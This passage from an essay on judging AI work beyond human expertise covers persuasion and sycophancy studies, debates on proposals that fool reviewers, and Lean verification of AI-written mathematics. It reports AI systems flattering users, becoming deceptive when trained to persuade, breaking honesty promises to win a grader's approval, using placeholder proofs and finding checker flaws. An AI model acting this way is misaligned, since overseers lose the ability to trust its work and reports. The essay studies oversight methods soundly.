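Studies of persuasion have found the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to their instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9%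 gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. But a message can persuade people without their judging it to be good work, so these results are only indirect evidence about inspection.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It had done well in most of the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

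Inspection did better than the approval ratings here. The experts couldn't say exactly what was wrong, but they had spent a lot of time with earlier models and noticed a difference that the users' ratings didn't show. OpenAI later decided to give such impressions more weight. But this is only one case, and the company doesn't say how often its testers have had similar doubts about models that turned out to be fine.

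In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), people used one of four versions of the same assistant to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, where a simulated user pressed the assistant to change its answers, that version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. Yet people found the more accurate version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. The accuracy test used different questions, so this doesn't show that people preferred wrong answers, and they may have disliked the assistant's manner instead. The quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

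Training can also lead a model to aim for its grader's approval. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded, then gave the copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

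A model that optimizes for the grader's approval and one that optimizes for good work will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work. A minister reading a plan can't tell which kind of model wrote it if the plan's important flaws are beyond the minister's understanding.

### Proposals that only look promising

Wentworth objected in 2022 that Leike's plan for automating alignment research would also favour proposals that fool the reviewers. In his view, evaluation isn't easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main difficulty.

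Wentworth supported this with a counting argument. Of all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those would be good. Being good is a complicated extra condition, so he expected the second group to be exponentially smaller than the first. To illustrate, another participant supposed that 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would work. A promising document picked at random would then have about one chance in 10³⁰ of working. Reviewers who spent longer on each document would find fewer of them promising, but this participant thought the basic problem would remain.

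Christiano replied that the argument applies equally to people. If it were right, almost everything that human researchers wrote to look like good alignment work would be persuasive but bad. He thought there was some truth in that, but a count that ignored the researcher's ability must be missing what matters. Wentworth answered that human authors can also rely on what they know about how they reached their conclusions.

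Christiano seems right about the count. Nobody writes proposals by picking documents at random, so the count is of little use unless we know how the producer searches. How a system learns also matters. One participant pointed out that a model trained only to imitate existing alignment research, with no reward for winning approval, would have this problem no more than researchers already do.

Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good proposals from ones that only looked good, but he distinguished two claims about evaluation. The stronger claim is that people can recognise every bad proposal, or at least never accept one. They could reject many good ones, because the AI system could use more computing power to produce others. If this claim were true, training on human approval would be enough for his plan. He thought it was probably false, though it might hold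 for the first systems able to do useful alignment research. The weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he was generally optimistic about that.

The weaker claim is easier to believe but offers much less protection. The economist with a ρ of 0.5 may be far better at judging plans than at writing them, and will still overrate the winner. Leike's point about rejecting good proposals also depends on the kind of errors reviewers make. In practice, it would mean generating more proposals and setting a higher bar. That helps with bell-curve errors, as it did when the economist read 10,000 plans instead of 100. With heavy-tailed errors, the proposals that clear the higher bar may mostly be those the reviewers misjudge worst.

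### When looking good takes good work

Christiano's reply in the wider dispute over verification and generation was more hopeful. He argued that someone who tries their hardest to make AI hardware that people will think is useful will usually end up making useful hardware. Deliberately making hardware that only seems useful appeared to him to be much harder. He expected the same of scientific theories and of papers in theoretical computer science, if people evaluate them carefully.

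He said it is obviously easier to fool the judge when the evaluation is short. When it is long and well-informed critics are looking for holes, he expected doing good work to quickly become the easier way to succeed, though that depends on the kind of work.

Chandna and colleagues' experiment fits this well. Their reward model had learned what people prefer rather than which answers are correct. Once both models could see the full passages, training for approval also made the answers more accurate, presumably because correct answers had become more likely to score well. But 28% of the answers were still wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those were.

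So Christiano's reply is strongest where the producer can do good work and the judge can usually tell it from work that only looks good. A buyer can test a graphics chip by running it. But for a system that writes unemployment plans, learning what economists like to read is much easier than learning what employers will do in four years. Something similar may explain why reviewers overrated the AI research ideas before anyone had tried them.

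The reply also gets weaker as the work gets better. Suppose the judge has a ceiling, as in the earlier model. Once a system's plans reach it, making them better no longer raises approval, but making them look better still can. Training on approval would then do little to produce superhuman plans, and might produce plans that only look superhuman.

### Brilliance supplied by the reader

Readers can also see brilliance in text that nobody has selected or trained to impress them. Pesce calls this "projected" superintelligence, as opposed to the "relative" kind, which is real. His example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 to imitate a psychotherapist by simple pattern-matching. Its users knew it was a program and still attributed understanding and empathy to it.

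Pesce thinks every generation of language models has had this effect on some users. He sees a danger that people who believe a model understands them will also trust it on subjects where it makes things up. A single system can be superhuman in one domain and owe its reputation in another to projection, so projection is hard to diagnose from one reader's reaction. Someone who fails to see the merit of a superhuman plan could also say that its admirers are imagining things.

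An explanation doesn't necessarily help readers judge whether an answer is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people judged an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. The share of accepted answers that were wrong was especially high when the explanation gave only the case for the answer, and lowest when people saw the case for and against. Each group had only 25 people.

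Pesce recommends literacy, by which he means understanding what the model actually does, but that may not be enough. In experiments described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), some people used an assistant that made false claims, without being told whether it was right. They were harder to persuade than people whose assistant made true claims, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But by the end they trusted their assistant just as much as the others trusted theirs. The researchers suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that the assistant itself is unreliable, and a minister with a five-year plan would not get that for a long time.

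## What can be added to inspection, and what is left for the eye

A minister who must decide on a five-year plan this month has to do so before seeing the results, but can do more than read the plan. Researchers have proposed several ways to test a system whose work people can't fully judge, and each reduces how much the judge has to assess.

### Catching a system in a contradiction

A judge who doesn't know the right answer may still see that two answers can't both be right. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) suggest testing superhuman models this way. They pick a logical rule that correct answers must obey, ask a model related questions, and look for answers that break the rule.

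Equivalent chess positions should get the same value. Once neither side can castle, for example, a position and its left-right mirror image offer the same chances. Fluri and colleagues found an engine that gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. A beginner who would lose every game to this engine can see that one of the evaluations must be wrong. In forecasting, they found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, predicted that sports records would improve and then get worse. The record time for the 100 metres can't rise unless officials cancel a result.

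A contradiction also puts a lower limit on the error. Suppose an engine gives White a 70% chance of winning in one position and 40% in an equivalent one. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of these figures is wrong by 15 percentage points or more.

This doesn't show that the system is worse than people, who contradict themselves too. Consistent answers can also be wrong. A forecaster who answers "50%" to every question is consistent, because the chances given for an event and its opposite always add up to 100%, but the forecasts are useless. Developers could also make an engine pass the mirror test by averaging its values for both versions of each position. The test would then stop finding errors, but the engine might hardly play better.

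The minister could ask the model how many jobs the wage subsidy will create in the whole country and, separately, in each region, and check whether the regional numbers add up to the national total. The minister still has to choose the rules for checking the answers, which can be hard. For example, a larger subsidy doesn't logically have to create more jobs, because the taxes that pay for it may eliminate jobs elsewhere. If the model's answers break the rule that larger subsidies create more jobs, they may be right for reasons the minister has missed.

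### Leaving the search to critics

Flaws are often easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to compare AI models on questions that people may be unable to mark. Its method accepts an answer unless another model, acting as critic, has convincingly refuted it. Each objection must include a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failed test, that someone can verify by reading only a small part of the answer.

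The procedure has four steps:

1. One model writes a question and its own answer. If a second model shows that the question is badly posed or the answer wrong, the researchers drop the question.
2. The second model answers the question, or gives up and loses.
3. The first model either accepts this answer or objects to it.
4. The two models may debate the objection, and a panel of other models votes on it. A unanimous vote is final. Otherwise people examine the objection and decide, and if they can't, the researchers drop the case.

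People might therefore only have to say whether a particular counterexample refutes a particular step of a 50-page proof, and they never have to say whether the whole proof is valid.

Nobody has to label the questions as easy or hard either, because the researchers estimate difficulty from the results:

P(the answer stands) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s − d))

where s is the strength of the model that answers and d is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the answer has a 50% chance of standing. If s is two units higher, the chance is 88%.

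Marro and colleagues tried this on mathematics with eight models. The scores agreed well with tests written by people, and the ranking stayed much the same when weaker models replaced people in the last step. This is encouraging because it suggests that an adjudicator can be much weaker than the contestants.

How much more likely an answer is to be right after surviving criticism depends on how many wrong answers the critics can refute. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and critics refute 70% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones. Of the 86 answers that survive, 93% are right. If the critics can refute only 10% of the wrong answers, 98 survive and 82% of those are right, barely above the original 80%. If surviving criticism were enough for a proof to count as correct, Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem would have counted as correct for eleven years. Marro and colleagues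 acknowledge that stronger critics might find errors that weaker ones miss.

The procedure has other weaknesses. People see only the objections the panel's models disagree about, so they can't correct a mistake that all the models share. A model can also lose with a correct answer if it leaves out too many steps for anyone to verify. That rule is sensible for a test, but it could mean rejecting some of the best work.

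It also works only where wrong answers leave evidence a person can check. If the unemployment plan spends the same money twice, a critic can point to the two lines in the budget. But if a critic says the unions will strike, the minister still has to judge whether that is true.

### Contests and secret answers

In a contest, the judge only needs to know the rules and who won. Chess engines have to play one another because grandmasters can't rank them by looking at their moves. The usual rating system, Elo, predicts a player's average score from the difference in ratings, D, counting a draw as half a win:

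expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

An engine rated 200 points above another should score about 76% against it. A third engine, rated 200 points higher still, should score about 91% against the weakest of the three. People can rate each new engine by playing it against a rival near its own level, so they can measure progress far beyond the point where they could win a game.

The rating measures strength against those rivals. An engine may beat one of them by exploiting a particular weakness, which is one reason to use many opponents. Judges still have to decide whether winning the game is what they care about. Two unemployment plans can't play each other. The ministry could have each model attack the other's plan, but the minister would have to decide which model had won the argument.

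AI systems can also compete by setting each other problems, but it is easy to set an unfair one. A system could ask its rival to guess a secret number. A less obvious example is to multiply two 400-digit primes and ask for the factors. Anyone can check the answer, but failing to find it mostly shows that the rival didn't already know the primes. Requiring the questioner to have a correct answer wouldn't exclude this problem. Marro and colleagues warn against treating a model's success at setting hard questions as a sign of general ability.

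An honest examiner can use the same trick by starting with an answer and building a problem that is much harder to solve than to mark.

### Problems that nobody has solved

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) describes a test of this kind. The examiner starts with a rule, has a language model follow it to produce a sequence, and shows the first few terms to the system being tested. One example begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", and the rule is to go clockwise around the Mediterranean. The examiner knows how the sequence continues without having to solve the puzzle.

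This is fair only if the terms point to one continuation. The sequence a, b, b, c, c has at least two possible continuations. The next term is c if a appears once, b twice and c three times, but d if every letter after a appears twice. Hernández-Orallo rejects a puzzle if another rule of about the same complexity fits the visible terms but continues differently. Longer sequences usually exclude more of these alternative rules.

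He then estimates the difficulty before anyone has solved the puzzle. For a given rule, he calculates

−log₂ P(rule) + log₂ T

Here P(rule) is the probability that a reference language model, having seen the terms, assigns to the wording of the rule, and T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) a model needs to work through the rule. The difficulty is the lowest score among all the rules that produce the right continuation. A rule that has a probability of about one in a million and takes 1,024 tokens to work through scores about 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Each extra bit doubles the search a general method might need.

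Twelve models did worse on Hernández-Orallo's first set of puzzles as the estimated difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.79), and their scores agreed fairly well with an established index of AI ability. Quite small models, with 14 billion parameters, could verify even very hard puzzles. He estimates that the test can certify difficulty up to about 190 bits beyond what the strongest model he tested can reach.

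The estimate is an upper limit, because nobody can search every possible rule and the examiner may have missed a simpler solution. A very capable system might find that solution and easily solve a puzzle that seemed to require superhuman ability. It might also find a simple rule that continues the puzzle differently and lose marks for a good answer, as the physics model did when specialists had made mistakes in the answer key. But the system could state its rule, and the examiner could run it and compare its complexity with that of the intended rule.

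It is harder to know whether a model that continues sequences well can also make good policy on unemployment. An examiner could come closer to testing this by inventing a simulated economy with hidden rules, asking the model for a policy, and running the simulation with that policy. This would test the model's skill only on the simulated economy, so economists would still have to judge how closely it resembled the real one.

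### Rediscovering relativity

Benrimoh and colleagues propose a test that also starts from a known answer, in this case a great discovery such as special relativity. A committee would review the developers' training method before revealing which discovery it had chosen. If it chose special relativity, the AI system would then learn only from material available before Einstein's 1905 paper. Historians would write questions like those he started from, such as how to explain the behaviour of light, without hinting at the solution or even suggesting that there is one. The system could ask for experimental results, and a separate team would supply them if the experiments were possible at the time. It would pass if it produced relativity, a formally equivalent theory, or a theory that included it.

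The judges would have to make sure that nothing from after 1905 had slipped into the data, and to decide what counts as equivalent. They wouldn't have to decide whether the idea is true or important, since physicists have had more than a century to do that.

Relativity could be awkward to judge. In 1904 the physicist Hendrik Lorentz published nearly the same equations that Einstein would use, but he kept the luminiferous ether. An AI system would have his work in its training data. If it corrected the equations but kept the ether, its theory could make the same predictions as Einstein's. Some experts would say that it had found relativity, and others would say that it had missed the point. They would have to read the theory to settle the disagreement.

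Passing the historical test would show that the system can match the greatest human work, but not that it can surpass it. Failure would be hard to interpret because the system would have had much less to learn from than a modern one. Benrimoh and colleagues would follow the historical test with current problems, some political or medical, for which the judges would no longer know the answer.

### What settled the mathematics of October 2026

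On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which gave mathematicians far more new work to judge than they could read. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and reported progress on 372, including full solutions to 63% of those 372. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

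About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, which at its best saved readers a lot of work. One 199-page manuscript proves that the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. (The proof of the full hypothesis overtook this result six weeks later.) Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard library, Mathlib. Someone outside OpenAI also repeated the check. An expert who confirms that the nine lines state the theorem correctly can know it is true without reading the 199 pages.

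Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends asking four questions about any AI-generated proof that comes with code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* summarises them as whether the formal statement matches the written theorem, whether the code compiles, whether the proof uses only the stated axioms, and whether a second checker agrees. These are much like the tests that the Riemann proof passed.

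Computers do most of the work on the last three, but they may need to be powerful. The Xena Project post describes looking at Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at the company's request. The writer's own machine ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Someone has to read the formal statement to answer the first question. The post gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is harmless because it makes the statement false, so no proof of it will compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the statement had excluded 0 but accidentally limited n to 4, a proof would compile,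 because Fermat proved that case.

For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but Xena Project reports that the code proves only a corollary. Anyone who assumed from the presence of Lean code that a computer had verified the conjecture would have been wrong. By 12 November nobody had systematically asked all four questions about the release, though the post's author had no reason to expect any of the tests to fail.

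Sometimes even the statement is too long to read comfortably. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for exceptional cases called sporadic groups. The Xena Project author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those definitions. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had proved it. If a definition described the wrong group, the list of groups would probably be missing a real one, and the theorem would be false and so unprovable. But a definition that let in too many groups could leave a weaker theorem that was still provable.

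Lean couldn't catch errors in papers that came without Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. None of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI revised 14 others, in some cases repairing a proof or correcting a statement. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised one error had spread to three papers, and that he suspected people would find more.

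Neither readers nor computers could quickly settle whether a result was right when it depended on other new results. One example is a claimed proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page proof relies on two other manuscripts from the release, which nobody had confirmed at the time. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

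A verified theorem can also have a faulty written proof. When an AI system translates a paper into Lean and reaches a faulty step, it may find another way to prove the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that something like this happened with a result on fluid flow that OpenAI announced in September. Their evidence is that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also prove that no algorithm can reliably resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose, a problem that is harder, in a precise sense, than telling whether a program halts. A mathematician can still compare a particular paper with its code. A mismatch matters to readers who want to learn the method from the paper, but not to those who only want to know whether the theorem is true.

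### Checking without understanding

*Limits of Truth* (Pesce, 2026) generalizes from cases like these by distinguishing verification from discernment. Verification establishes that a piece of work meets a stated requirement, while discernment includes knowing whether the requirement was worth stating and what the result means. Pesce claims that verification remains possible however large the capability gap is, but that discernment fails whenever there is a gap.

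He illustrates this with Herodotus's story of Croesus, the king of Lydia. To find a reliable oracle, Croesus had messengers ask seven of them what he was doing on a certain day. The oracle at Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. Croesus then asked Delphi whether to attack Persia, and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own. In Pesce's reading, the test had worked and the answer was accurate, but Croesus misunderstood it.

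The first half of Pesce's claim is nearly right. A proof checker applies the same rules to every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. Pesce also writes that a checker can't be outsmarted because it has no mind, but it can still have bugs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including in the part that checks proofs. So a more capable producer does make the check riskier. Lean's developers have responded by adding four more checkers, and a false proof would now have to get past all of them. Claude wrote one of the four under close supervision and proved it consistent.

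The second half is too strong. People who read the nine-line statement about the zeta function know what the model proved, however much better at mathematics it is than they are. Being able to understand the question matters more. Mathematicians had asked most of the famous questions long before an AI system answered them. Discernment is more likely to fail when AI systems also choose the questions and write the definitions, which is the situation Pesce worries about most. He accepts that tools and other AI models can help people understand more, but people have to trust the output of those models if they can't check it.

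Formalisation has become much faster. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human work. Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's theorem took 11 days. People haven't become any faster at reading definitions, so reading them may now be the slowest part of the process. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are experts in Lean, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly is likely to cause lasting damage.

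Someone also has to be able to do this reading. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, fears that the United States is losing people who can recognise when a result is profound or a formal statement addresses the wrong question. George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, and Harvard has cut its overall doctoral intake by more than half. Park is arguing for more public funding for mathematics, so readers may want to discount the alarm a little, but the examples are good.

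In May 2026, a proof by an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and had to simplify and improve it before others could use it. One attempt to formalise the proof in Lean failed because Lean's libraries lacked the necessary number theory. The AI system had filled the gap with placeholders that the computer accepted but that proved nothing. Another team succeeded, but only by assuming the two deepest results the proof relied on. People who didn't know the subject could easily have taken the first attempt for a finished proof, or failed to see how much the second one assumed.

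AI systems may also learn to notice such things, perhaps better than mathematicians do. But someone would then have to judge how good the systems were at it, and people who had never learned the mathematics would be poorly placed to do that.

### Verdicts that no check delivers

Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem matters. Leech and colleagues rated the OpenAI results on significance, originality, practical use and whether they enable further work, separately from correctness. They rated the zeta function result as unprecedented in significance and of no practical use, and quoted an opinion that there was not much original in it. They also counted apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but noted that AI systems chose those 500.

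Whether mathematicians keep using a result is a partial outcome test. Four other manuscripts in the release already cite the result on the zeta function, and if mathematicians are still using it in twenty years, it was probably important. But popularity isn't quite the same as importance, and people can't wait twenty years to decide what to read. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that the mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI plans to pay for workshops where people can try to understand the main results.

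Park wants AI systems to put the claims behind serious decisions into a form that a computer can check, but concedes that a valid proof can rest on false premises. Suppose the model proves that a wage subsidy will raise youth employment, provided that employers don't sack older workers to make room for subsidised ones. A computer can verify every step, but that doesn't show that the proof applies to this country, where employers might do exactly that. Someone who knows the country's employers has to notice that the whole proof depends on this assumption.

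Finally, the stated goal may be the wrong one. The minister asked for a plan that halves youth unemployment in five years. Official figures usually count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so a plan could meet the goal by moving half of the unemployed young people into pointless training courses. The minister could add that the number of young people in work must rise. But under the usual international definition, anyone who does one hour of paid work a week counts as employed, so a plan could meet that condition by creating thousands of jobs with very few hours. The minister would find these loopholes by reading the plans and seeing that they met the wording of the request but not its purpose. A more capable system might find loopholes that the minister wouldn't recognise.

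Even if every loophole were closed, the minister might have asked for the wrong thing. If the aim was to let young people afford to leave their parents' homes, the country may have needed cheaper housing more than a wage subsidy.
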